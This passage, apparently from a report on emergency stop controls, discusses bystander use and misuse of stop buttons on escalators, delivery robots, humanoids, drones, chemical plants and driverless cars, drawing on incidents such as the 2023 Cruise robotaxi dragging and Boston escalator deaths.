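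Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, by video call. They showed them pictures and videos of pavement robots and asked how they would like to interact with them. Voice commands and touchpads were popular. Three people liked speech because it would not interrupt what they were doing, but another worried that the software would misunderstand accents and preferred a screen. Two people liked physical buttons because they simplify complicated commands, and two others favoured phone apps. One wheelchair user already gestures to other vehicles and thought the same might work with robots, if they could recognise her gestures accurately.

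Speech recognition did badly in a public library in Duisburg, one of the places where Memmesheimer and colleagues tried it. Pepper, a humanoid robot, recommended books there, but background noise and an unstable network led to misunderstandings. In the one library conversation that a panel scored, Pepper often misinterpreted the visitor and got stuck processing, and its success rate was about 43 per cent. One conversation is very little evidence, and recognising the word "stop" is much easier than discussing books. But a street is usually noisier than a library, so a voice command should supplement a button, not replace it.

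Han and colleagues also interviewed eight robotics practitioners and ran four design workshops, each pairing a practitioner with someone who has a mobility disability. Emergency buttons came up several times, with different functions. One wheelchair user wanted a button that would make an obstructed robot move somewhere safer. The pair who designed a snow-plough robot wanted a button that would move the robot and contact its operators if it got stuck. Another pair, working on a robot that guides people across the road, proposed a button that would give access to emergency equipment.

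These wishes make sense, and Ackerman's experience at the blocked kerb ramp supports the first two. But if a red mushroom button stops one robot and makes another drive off, a stranger can't know what will happen when she presses it. The robot could drag someone whose coat is caught under a wheel. A control that moves the robot should therefore look different from the stop, and the stop should override it.

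The participants described what they would want in imagined encounters, and two of the practitioners warned that people may not act as they say they would. Han and colleagues also caution that voice interaction may not suit people with visual impairments, who may even find it unwelcome. A safety engineer they interviewed questioned how effective human intervention would be in an extreme case, such as a robot running into a toddler.

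### What the button tests covered

Memmesheimer and colleagues assessed three robots for usefulness, interaction, safety and economic viability in a project that ran from 2023 to 2025. The robots were Pepper, the litter collector and a floor sweeper, which was tested in a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station. As everyone involved had agreed, the team checked that each robot had an emergency stop button and that it worked. This is easier than testing whether strangers can use the button.

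In November 2024, in closed-off test areas, the panel pressed the buttons on the litter collector and the sweeper, and both robots stopped immediately. The safety experts used pass or fail criteria, and the results include no stopping times or distances. Pepper stayed on its charging station throughout, so the panel saw no need for complex safety tests.

The robots then moved to public places, but the panel did not repeat the safety tests because the robots had not changed. That was reasonable for the circuits, but the people nearby were now passers-by instead of invited experts, and the tests could not show whether a passer-by would notice the button or dare to approach it. A useful next trial would time how long people who have never seen the robot take to stop it without instructions. Participants should include children, wheelchair users, blind people and deaf people.

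The same trial could ask people whether they thought the stop had worked, because a halted robot may only be waiting for someone to pass. The panel found that the litter collector's coloured status signals weren't always clear. Adding more signals may not help, as the panel also warned that combining lights, projections, icons and speech in the underpass could overwhelm people in a confined space. A button that stays down already gives a sign that people can see and feel. A distinct sound would help a blind person who is no longer touching the button, and a steady light would help a deaf person standing further away.

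### Driverless cars with no outside control

On the night of 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi killed a shop cat named KitKat in San Francisco. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) gives the account of Meg Brigman, a bystander. She saw the cat walk under the front of the taxi while it was waiting for passengers, and she crouched to lure him out. He retreated towards the back, and when the taxi pulled away, a rear tyre hit him. Brigman said she hadn't known whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, and that she "sort of froze".

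Waymo said at first that the cat had "darted" under the car as it pulled away. Mission Local (2025) reported that security footage contradicted this. The footage shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds, and the car driving off within seconds of Brigman backing away. A Waymo spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had not mentioned Brigman because it did not want to suggest she was to blame. She said the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path.

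Brigman's presence may have been holding the car back. If so, she was acting as a stop control without knowing it, and she released the car when she stepped back. She later wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car, but her partner told her that would have been far too risky. A latching button would have let her stop the car and then move away.

This case is about as favourable to an outside button as any could be. The car was stationary, Brigman was within arm's reach, and she had understood the danger before the car moved. She might still have frozen or failed to notice the button, but pressing it would have been physically easy. Her only official remedy was a QR code on the outside of the car, which led to a webpage with contact information. Few people could find the code, scan it, reach an employee and explain the problem before the car left.

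Better sensors might have prevented the death without any help from Brigman. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and said that human drivers can't see the road below their cars either. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under and remembered it was there. A driver might also have wondered why a woman was crouching in front of the car. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but that this one probably couldn't tell that a crouching stranger might signal a problem. If a gesture control recognises only official signals, most of the people who will need it can't use it.

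Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, wants the company to add sensors under its cars and a way for people outside to communicate with them. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that San Francisco's police department has also asked for exterior microphones, because officers have to put their heads inside the cars to speak to Waymo's remote staff. A microphone would speed up a relayed stop, but a remote worker would still have to listen, understand and act. In earlier incidents described in The Truth About Cars' *Driverless Cars Cause Headaches for First Responders*, a firefighter smashed a window to stop a driverless car and a police officer threw a flare in front of one.

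The clearest proposal for a physical control is Weinstein's (2025) post to a privacy mailing list, *By LAW, autonomous vehicles need an external EMERGENCY STOP button!* He wants the law to require an obvious outside button on every vehicle that drives itself without a safety driver. The button would work only while the vehicle was stationary or moving slowly. This restriction conflicts with ISO's principle that an emergency stop must be available at all times, but it makes little practical difference, because an outside button is useless on a fast-moving car anyway. The restriction would also give people less reason to run up to moving cars.

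No manufacturer appears to have answered Weinstein's proposal publicly, and politicians have concentrated on other measures. After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, called for legislation that would let counties vote on banning self-driving vehicles, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has proposed braking rules for automated vehicles that do not require a stop button for anyone inside or outside, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. NHTSA argued that passengers might misuse a manual driving control, by accident or on purpose. Industry guidance, by contrast, recommends giving passengers an emergency stop or a way to call for help, ANSI (2020) reported, but neither would help a person crouching beside the car.

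NHTSA's worry about misuse would apply even more to an outside button, which any passerby could press. Strangers can already stop these cars by standing in front of them. KQED reported on two men who blocked a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. An outside button would make such harassment easier and, if it latched, could leave her stranded after the men had walked away. Letting Waymo's remote staff release the button after checking the cameras would limit this danger. But they could also release it while somebody was still under the car, where the cameras can't see, so they would need to speak to the person who pressed the button before letting the car move.

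## How often people use, ignore or misuse a stop

Meg Brigman had no stop button to press when the taxi drove off in San Francisco. At Davis station near Boston, an escalator choked a man for more than twenty minutes, and no traveller pressed its stop button in that time.

### Two accidents on the same escalator

Steven McCluskey, 40, lost his footing near the bottom of a moving escalator shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen people walked past him. According to press coverage that Perez cites, they were using the staircase alongside, and two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. The stop button had the legally required markings and signs. An employee of the MBTA, Boston's transit authority, stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died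 ten days later.

Accounts differ on when the first call for help came. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by rang 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, and that this call brought the MBTA's staff. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on records that NBC Boston reviewed, reports that nobody had yet contacted the emergency services when the employee stopped the escalator. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was going through the checklist for opening the station. Pressing the button in the first minute would have stopped the steps from pulling McCluskey's shirt tighter, though it would not have untangled it.

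The same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). This time the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, as WHDH reported in *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and her hand was injured. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. After McCluskey's death, the MBTA had launched a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator with the emergency button.

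The campaign may not be the reason someone helped the woman in July, because the two accidents also differed in other ways. Her rescuer was riding the same escalator just ahead of her and was probably close to the button at the bottom. In February the people who passed were on the stairs, and some may have assumed that a man lying there so early in the morning was drunk or asleep. By July, many people in Boston had also seen the footage of his death on the news, which could have taught them about the button as well as any campaign.

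Chance could also explain the difference. If the campaign changed nothing, and somebody presses the button promptly in a fraction *p* of such accidents, the probability that somebody presses it promptly in the second accident but not the first is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 25 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and 16 per cent if *p* is 0.8, high enough that the difference gives no reason to think anything changed.

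In another accident on an MBTA escalator, in June 2026, passers-by stopped the escalator after it caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). That fits the idea that publicity helped. But someone also used the stop in 2011, long before this campaign, when an MBTA escalator malfunctioned and ice hockey fans on their way to a parade fell on top of one another. The partner of a man at the bottom told NBC10 Boston that two fans pulled people off him while somebody else hit the stop button.

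News reports can't show how often people fail to press an escalator's stop button, because a filmed death gets far more coverage than an escalator that somebody stopped in time. A researcher would need roughly 60 accidents from before the campaign and 60 from after it to detect a rise in prompt presses from, say, 70 to 90 per cent. The MBTA could get a better estimate by counting every entrapment, including those that hurt nobody, and comparing its record with that of a city that ran no campaign.

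### Why bystanders hold back

Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this kind of hesitation in a 1968 experiment, in which they let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke within six minutes, but only one in ten did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Someone who sees others walk past a man on an escalator may likewise conclude that nothing is wrong and walk on, which gives the next person the same impression.

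This explanation may not fit Davis station well, though. A dozen people in twenty minutes is an average of one every hundred seconds, so unless they arrived in groups, many would have had nobody to copy. Later research also suggests that the presence of other people matters less when the danger is obvious. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones.

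Recordings of real incidents are more encouraging. Perez cites *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), in which Richard Philpot and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

But people recognise a fight immediately, whereas a machine that is hurting someone may look and sound much as usual. Philpot and colleagues also counted any attempt to help as intervening, which would include the two bystanders at Davis station who pulled at McCluskey. Those two noticed he was in trouble and were willing to touch a stranger, but they didn't stop the escalator.

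When something is stuck, people usually pull. To press the button instead, they have to think of the machine as something they can switch off. This would be harder with a pavement robot, since most people have used escalators all their lives but have never touched a delivery robot. The two passers-by who run to the pinned wheelchair will probably start by pulling at the robot too.

### People whose job is to press the button

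Someone who has agreed to watch a machine and already has a hand on its stop button avoids most of these problems. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes what such people did while professional dancers improvised with robot arms. Over five three-day workshops, the dancers learned to move with two arms linked so that one copied the other. One dancer steered the first arm by hand, and another responded to the second arm. Each arm had its own emergency stop button, and a team member stood ready to press it.

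In one episode, the dancer steering the robot had her eyes closed and swung her arm down and to the left. The robot's matching arm brushed the back of the other dancer, who was crouching underneath and quickly ducked. The person at the stop button saw the contact and tensed up, with her hand over the button, but did not press it. She said afterwards that she had been uncomfortable and had nearly stopped the robot, but held back because she believed the dancer was taking the risk on purpose and had the skill to handle it.

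The dancer later called it one of the nicest moments with the robot, so the button holder was arguably right not to press the button. But she was relying on her knowledge of that dancer. A stranger who sees a child dodging around a delivery robot can't tell as easily whether the child is playing or trying to get away.

In the other episode, a team member replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm by mistake. A dancer was leaning back on cushions nearby, with prostheses off, and wasn't expecting to dance. Over about ten seconds, the people in the room began to notice something was wrong. The button holder followed the arm with her eyes, the dancer drew both arms in, and the person at the control computer made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. Then the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The button holder pressed the button about two seconds later,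 as the arm came close to the dancer's left thigh.

Those two seconds are a useful check on the bystander reaction time assumed in the stopping distances above. This woman had been briefed and given a task, had been following the arm for some time, and already had a hand over the button. A passer-by who has to spot the danger, find the button and reach for it will usually need longer.

When the trained colleague pressed the stop button, the robot froze with a loud clunk, and she said "sorry". She had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was enjoying the session, and she later recalled worrying that she hadn't pressed the button properly. Benford and colleagues suggest that people should practise beforehand to learn how the button feels. If she apologised for a correct stop in a laboratory, a stranger may well hesitate to stop a company's robot in front of a crowd.

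The workshops were an artistic exploration with skilled volunteers, and the paper describes three episodes from 60 recorded clips. These episodes show how a person can come to press the stop or not press it, but not how often either happens.

Pilots abandon the landing in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. An approach is unstable when the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up close to the runway. Pilots are trained and authorised to climb away when this happens, which they call a go-around, and their rules require it. Most unstable approaches presumably still end in a normal landing, which would teach pilots that they can get away with continuing.

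People can miss a danger when it looks like a familiar fault. In 2014 a release of toxic gas killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had warned the control room of high pressure, but the staff attributed it to a common, long-standing problem with liquid in the vent pipes. Similarly, somebody who sees delivery robots get stuck at kerbs every day could assume that a robot stuck against a person is just stuck at a kerb again.

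### Stops that nobody used and stops that did not exist

Pilots and the travellers at Davis station had a means of stopping but did not use it. In many incidents with AI systems, nobody had provided one. Perez also had his two language models sort his 1,213 incidents by whether a stop was available. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those, a stop was available but unused, and in the other 632 it would have been possible but was absent.

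Only 64 of the 632 incidents where a stop was absent involved physical harm, so little of this evidence concerns machines that can hurt someone on a pavement. In 51 of those 64, the missing element was technical rather than legal.

The counts do not give a reliable rate of use, because the database collects reported harms, and a robot that a passer-by halted before it hurt anyone will seldom appear in it. If somebody made a stop in the remaining 241 incidents, then people used a stop in 41 per cent of the 581 incidents where one was available. The true rate may be far higher.

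This section also uses "available" broadly, to cover both physical buttons and legal powers, such as a regulator's authority to order a product withdrawn. An official who delays an order for months and a traveller who walks past a red button both count as leaving a stop unused, although the remedies would be very different.

The most serious weakness is that the two models agreed in only 60 per cent of cases on whether a stop was feasible. They would have agreed about 55 per cent of the time if they had chosen at random between "available but unused" and "possible but absent", in the proportions of the final count. With more answers to choose from, chance agreement would be lower, and 60 per cent would be a better result. The count of incidents without a stop is probably more reliable, because whether somebody stopped a system is a question of fact.

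### How often people stop machines without cause

A *false stop* is one that somebody makes when no danger requires it, by mistake or on purpose. Railways have counted the deliberate ones. Perez reports that Greater Anglia, a train company in eastern England, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. On average, there was one every 40 hours, and each caused about 19 minutes of delay.

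For a company that carries tens of millions of passengers a year, 219 might be a small number. The alarm does not always apply the brakes, but the driver has to deal with it. The delays were long because a stationary train holds up those behind it on the same track, whereas a false stop on a delivery robot would usually hold up one parcel. The figure also leaves out honest mistakes and genuine alarms, so a robot maker can't use it to estimate what share of all presses would be false.

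A false stop on an escalator can injure people, because the steps halt abruptly and riders may fall. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, according to a 1989 Washington Post article that Perez cites. The earlier policy may well have prevented some falls, but it also made the people near the victim less likely to know they could stop the escalator.

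People can make a driverless car stop needlessly even if it has no stop button. In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. The cars' sensors registered the cone as abnormal, and the cars stayed still until somebody removed it. The group published videos of the method to protest against the companies' plans to expand. Waymo called the protest vandalism. California's regulators approved the expansion in August.

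The activists had in effect found a stop that anyone could use, although the companies hadn't intended to provide one. It was a protective stop, because the car's own sensors triggered it. The activists considered the cars a danger to the city, but they weren't rescuing anyone at the time, so these were false stops in the sense used here. The cone is nearly useless to a person in real danger, because few people carry one and placing it means walking up to the front of the car. A company that omits an outside button to avoid misuse can therefore still face misuse, without giving people in danger a practical way to stop the car.

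Delivery robots are smaller and slower, and they attract children. When Dražen Brščić and colleagues let a humanoid robot patrol a shopping mall in Osaka, children repeatedly blocked its path, and some hit or kicked it. Their 2015 paper describes a program that steered the robot towards adults when it predicted trouble. Adults also interfere, as Carolyn Marvin did when she stood in front of the Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia. A large red button would make it easier for both children and adults to stop a robot than standing in its way.

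Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 robots, each robot passes 500 people a day, and one pass in 100,000 leads to a prank press. The fleet's controllers would have to deal with five false stops a day. If one pass in 10 million leads to a real emergency, they would see one every twenty days, or about 100 pranks for each real emergency.

A controller in that position could restart every robot without looking and be right in about 99 of 100 cases. Even rare misuse can therefore gradually make controllers less likely to check before a restart.

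### Discouraging pranks without discouraging rescuers

One approach is to make false stops less harmful instead of rarer. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres. Riders are much less likely to fall in a gradual stop. But at a typical speed of half a metre a second, an escalator that used the whole distance would take six seconds to stop and would pull at any trapped clothing throughout, so an emergency stop has to be quicker. A small delivery robot has no passengers who could fall, so it can stop quickly at little risk, at least on level ground.

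Schools often fit hinged plastic covers over fire alarms to reduce false alarms, and some covers sound a siren when lifted. A cover protects against accidental knocks and makes a casual prank slightly harder. On an emergency stop, though, lifting the cover adds a second action, which conflicts with ISO's rule that a single human action must start the stop. The extra action would also be hardest for the people who most need an easy control, such as someone with a weak grip or someone with one hand held by the machine. A raised ring around the button prevents many accidental presses without adding a step, but a ring that is too high would get in the way of someone pressing with a fist or an elbow.

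A siren on the button itself looks more promising, because it would draw attention that a person in danger wants and pranksters generally don't. The sound would also confirm that the stop had worked. Some people would hesitate to set off a siren because they aren't sure the danger is real, so it should start only after the press, when worry about the noise is less likely to stop them.

Delivery robots already carry cameras, which could help a company identify someone who keeps pressing the button for fun. Without cameras, responsibility is hard to trace when anyone may use a control. Perez illustrates this with *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), an escalator case in which Maryland's highest court declined to infer that the store was at fault. Cameras are unlikely to deter someone with a trapped leg from pressing the button, but they might deter a bystander who has reasons to avoid the police.

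Recording an emergency does not bring help. The cameras at Davis station filmed McCluskey for more than twenty minutes before a member of staff reached him. Pressing a robot's stop button should immediately show a controller live video, so that they can check for pranks and see whether someone needs help.

British railways have long used fines to deter misuse of emergency alarms. In 1933 the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and today anyone who sets off an emergency system "without reasonable cause" risks a fine of up to £1,000. Greater Anglia still had 219 malicious alarms, though that figure doesn't show whether there would have been more without the fine. A person who makes an honest mistake for a good reason is at little legal risk. But someone deciding in two seconds reads the word "penalty" and not the exception, so a threat printed beside the button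 will probably deter some of the people the button is meant to protect.

A sign could do more good by telling people they are allowed to use the stop. After the July accident, the MBTA told riders in a statement that "any member of the public can stop an escalator by pressing the red button". Such permission matters even more on a delivery robot, because strangers may think they need the company's approval. If the company is willing to keep the promise, the sign could also say that nobody will be punished for stopping the robot in good faith. The text belongs beside the button rather than on it, so that people who can't read it still see a plain red stop.

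More visible signs will also produce more pranks, as Washington's officials feared. Signs are not always enough, since McCluskey died beside a properly marked button. The City of Cambridge advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. That is sensible for a fixed machine, but few pedestrians will inspect every robot that comes towards them.

Training suits people who meet the machine regularly, such as station staff, shopkeepers on a delivery route and school crossing guards. They could practise on a robot with a working button, learn how far it travels after they press it and hear what a successful stop sounds like. The pilots' record suggests that training should include borderline cases, where carrying on usually turns out fine, because people tend not to stop in those cases even when they have full authority to. The wider public will never get that much practice.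 A company could still park a robot outside a school for an afternoon and let children and parents try the button, but this would also teach the children how to halt a delivery.

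## Machines that become more dangerous when stopped suddenly

A child who stops a small delivery robot on level ground for fun usually only delays a parcel, but pressing the emergency stop on some other machines could hurt somebody. Switching a machine off makes it safe only if it stays where it is without power, holds no energy that needs active control and isn't in anyone's way. A walking robot fails the first condition, a chemical reactor the second and a car on a railway crossing the third.

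The designer, rather than the person pressing the button, has to decide in advance what the button will do. The right choice depends on the physical reason a sudden stop is dangerous.

### Balance: humanoid robots

A humanoid robot stands still by constantly making small corrections with its motors, as a person does with her ankles and hips. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Its safe state is therefore to stand still with the motors running.

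In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how much of such a stop engineers can certify under today's machine safety standards. They work for Siemens, which made many of the parts they used. Their Unitree G1 robot carried a one-inch cube between two points in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A conveyor closed off most of the edge, and the open side had a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone crossing it.

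The system had one safety function. If someone crossed the beams or pressed the emergency stop button, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill. It had to stay stopped until an operator cleared the cause and confirmed the reset on a control panel. If the radio link failed, the robot had to stop by itself. The robot also had a laser scanner that halted it in front of obstacles, but the team left the scanner out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

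To test how the robot responds to a lost link, the team switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and halted the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still pass all twelve trials about 7 per cent of the time. The team also planned trials in which someone would cross the beams or press the button while the robot was walking or handling the cube, and left the reliability results and full stopping distances to a later study.

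A stop command normally reaches a walking robot in about a tenth of a second, but the robot then needs another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stand still. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it has to put its foot down first. Braking harder doesn't always help, because stopping too sharply can tip the robot over.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, or nearer 1.3 seconds if the radio message takes the longest time the system tolerates. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks towards the machine at 1.6 metres a second, so she would cover nearly 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds. The beams would have to be at least that far from the robot, but the shorter side of the workspace is less than 1.8 metres. The robot may also be walking towards her.

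Ding and colleagues compare the humanoid's emergency stop with a Siemens one for ordinary machines. The Siemens stop reaches performance level *e*, the highest, with about seven dangerous failures in a billion hours, partly because two monitored switches cut the power. In the humanoid, the manufacturer's balancing software takes the place of those switches, and nobody has established how often it fails. The robot's onboard computer, which receives the stop command, isn't safety-rated either. So although engineers can assess the sensors and the safety controller with established methods, the team claims no rating for the whole chain.

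The team tentatively compares the robot's halt to a category 1 stop. But if the motors stay powered while the robot stands, the halt looks more like a category 2 stop, which doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. A robot could meet the rule by crouching or lying down before its power goes off, but this would take longer and need more room.

Someone who feels threatened by a walking humanoid should have a button that makes it stand still and hold its position. After pressing it, she should move back by more than the robot's height, because it can still fall if its balancing software fails. The stop also needs to relax the robot's grip, or the robot might keep holding her arm. Nobody should disconnect the battery until the robot is lying down or firmly supported.

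### Lift: drones

A multirotor drone has no wings to glide on, so it stays in the air only while its rotors push air downwards. If its power fails at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground in about 2.5 seconds at 87 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A 2-kilogram drone would hit with about 590 joules, as much energy as a 60-kilogram person gains by falling one metre.

A drone in trouble should therefore hover or land while it still can. Hovering gives people time to clear the space below, but it drains the battery and only postpones the landing. A descent from 30 metres at 2 metres a second takes 15 seconds, during which the drone may drift towards a road or a crowd. A parachute can help if the motors fail completely, provided the drone is high enough for it to open.

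When a drone is tangled in somebody's hair or clothing, the spinning rotors are the main danger, so it is right to cut the power at once. A button on the drone's body works well here, because anyone who can reach it is close enough for the rotors to hurt them, and the drone has only a short way to fall. Nobody can reach the button while the drone is overhead, and a radio command that let any stranger bring a drone down would invite pranks, so people on the ground will usually depend on the pilot. They should move out from underneath and ask the pilot to land somewhere clear.

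### Momentum: escalators

When an escalator stops, friction holds the riders' feet in place while their upper bodies keep moving. Washington's glide stop, at its gentlest, slowed riders at only about 0.08 metres per second squared. An emergency stop that halts the steps within 20 centimetres (an assumed distance) takes 0.8 seconds and slows riders more than seven times as hard. Somebody holding the handrail would probably stay upright, but an older person carrying a suitcase down might fall and could knock over the people below.

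Someone whose scarf is caught in the machinery still needs a quick stop. The button triggers the same stop whether a rider is trapped or someone pressed it needlessly, so the designer has to make that stop as gentle as possible while keeping it fast enough to protect a trapped rider.

If the escalator has caught someone, the nearest person should press the button immediately, shouting to the other riders to hold on as she reaches for it. If it is only making a strange noise, she can keep people from stepping on and let the staff stop it slowly once it is empty. A driverless bus with standing passengers has the same problem at higher speeds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the rate assumed earlier for a car, would be almost ten times as harsh as the escalator's emergency stop.

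### Stored energy: process plants

Unlike a pavement robot, which stops moving when it loses power, a chemical reactor may heat up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat inside 5 tonnes of liquid, and a cooling pump removes it. If somebody cuts the power to the whole plant, the pump stops but the reaction continues. If the liquid has a heat capacity typical of organic liquids, it warms by about 3 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so the heating accelerates and the pressure rises until part of the equipment bursts.

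The operators therefore have to shut the reactor down in a set order. They stop the feed first and keep the pump and stirrer running until the contents have cooled. Then they can release the remaining pressure and switch off the power. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Engineers work out the sequence beforehand and back it up with layers of protection: the operators' response to alarms, an automatic shutdown system, relief valves and physical containment.

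The automatic system uses sensors, control logic and valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the process towards that state. For example, a spring might close the feed valve when the electricity holding it open fails.

These controllers run on software, which attackers can alter. Perez reports that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to its safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

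An emergency button in such a plant should start the shutdown sequence and leave the main power on. A visitor who smells gas should raise the alarm and leave, pressing a marked shutdown button if she passes one. She should not touch valves or power switches, because she can't know which ones keep the reaction under control. Smaller machines store energy too. A robot may hold up its arm with compressed air, and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire after someone has switched the robot off.

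### Location: driverless cars

A stationary car doesn't fall over or heat up, but it may be in a dangerous place. Car makers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its journey. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes the industry's standard definition, from SAE J3016, which describes a "stable stopped" condition that a vehicle enters "to reduce the risk of crash". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be.

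How a self-driving car can stop depends on how badly it has failed. An investigation report that Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company then mostly owned by General Motors, filed with a Californian regulator includes the company's five levels of failure. At the third level, the car could still pull over at the side of the road. At the fourth, it would slow down gradually while steering out of dangerous areas such as junctions. At the fifth, when its main self-driving function had failed completely, it would stop quickly in its lane, so the cars with the most serious faults were likely to stop in the most dangerous places.

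*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that a vehicle that immobilises itself can raise the risk to other people while lowering its own risk of crashing. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software can't interpret the scene is working as its designers intended, and it hits nobody. An engineer who looks only for malfunctions and crashes would count the stop as a success even if it blocked a fire engine.

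San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. This is only weak evidence that the incidents were harmless, because it is hard to prove that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived two minutes earlier. But it also means that nobody can yet compare the danger of stopping with the danger of a car that keeps driving when its software can't interpret the situation.

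Their argument is strongest when many cars stop at once. A concert once overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street away from the concert. An earthquake could strand a whole fleet the same way, just when emergency crews needed the roads.

Koopman and Widen propose widening the definition of a loss to include harm to the society around the vehicle. They would also have engineers treat safety as a set of limits the vehicle must respect, as well as a total risk to reduce. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software estimates a low risk of collision. Another rule might keep robotaxis off a street where one has already got stuck.

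A railway crossing is an especially dangerous place for a driverless car to stop, because the driver of an approaching train will often see the car too late. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, assuming it brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared. A driverless car should enter a crossing only when there is room for it on the other side. If it develops a fault on the tracks, it should keep rolling until it is clear, even if this damages the car.

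A bystander who sees a driverless car stuck on railway tracks should get everyone out of the car and well away from the tracks, then call the railway's emergency number, which many crossings display. If the car is still creeping forward and nobody is in its path, she should let it keep moving. On an ordinary street, she should stop a car that is about to hurt someone, but if it is only in the way, she needs the remote staff to move it.

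### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Pulling over usually leaves a car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but on 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco tried to pull over while a woman was underneath it.

Most of what is known comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show the company in the best possible light. The facts about the dragging are easier to believe because they damage Cruise.

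At about 9.29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled. The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's first contact with her.

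| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi's software sends its first braking command |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
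| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her leg |

The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

Exponent traced this second movement to the car's software misidentifying where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the car's lidar, the laser sensors the collision software used to locate her. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already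 in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so it set off again.

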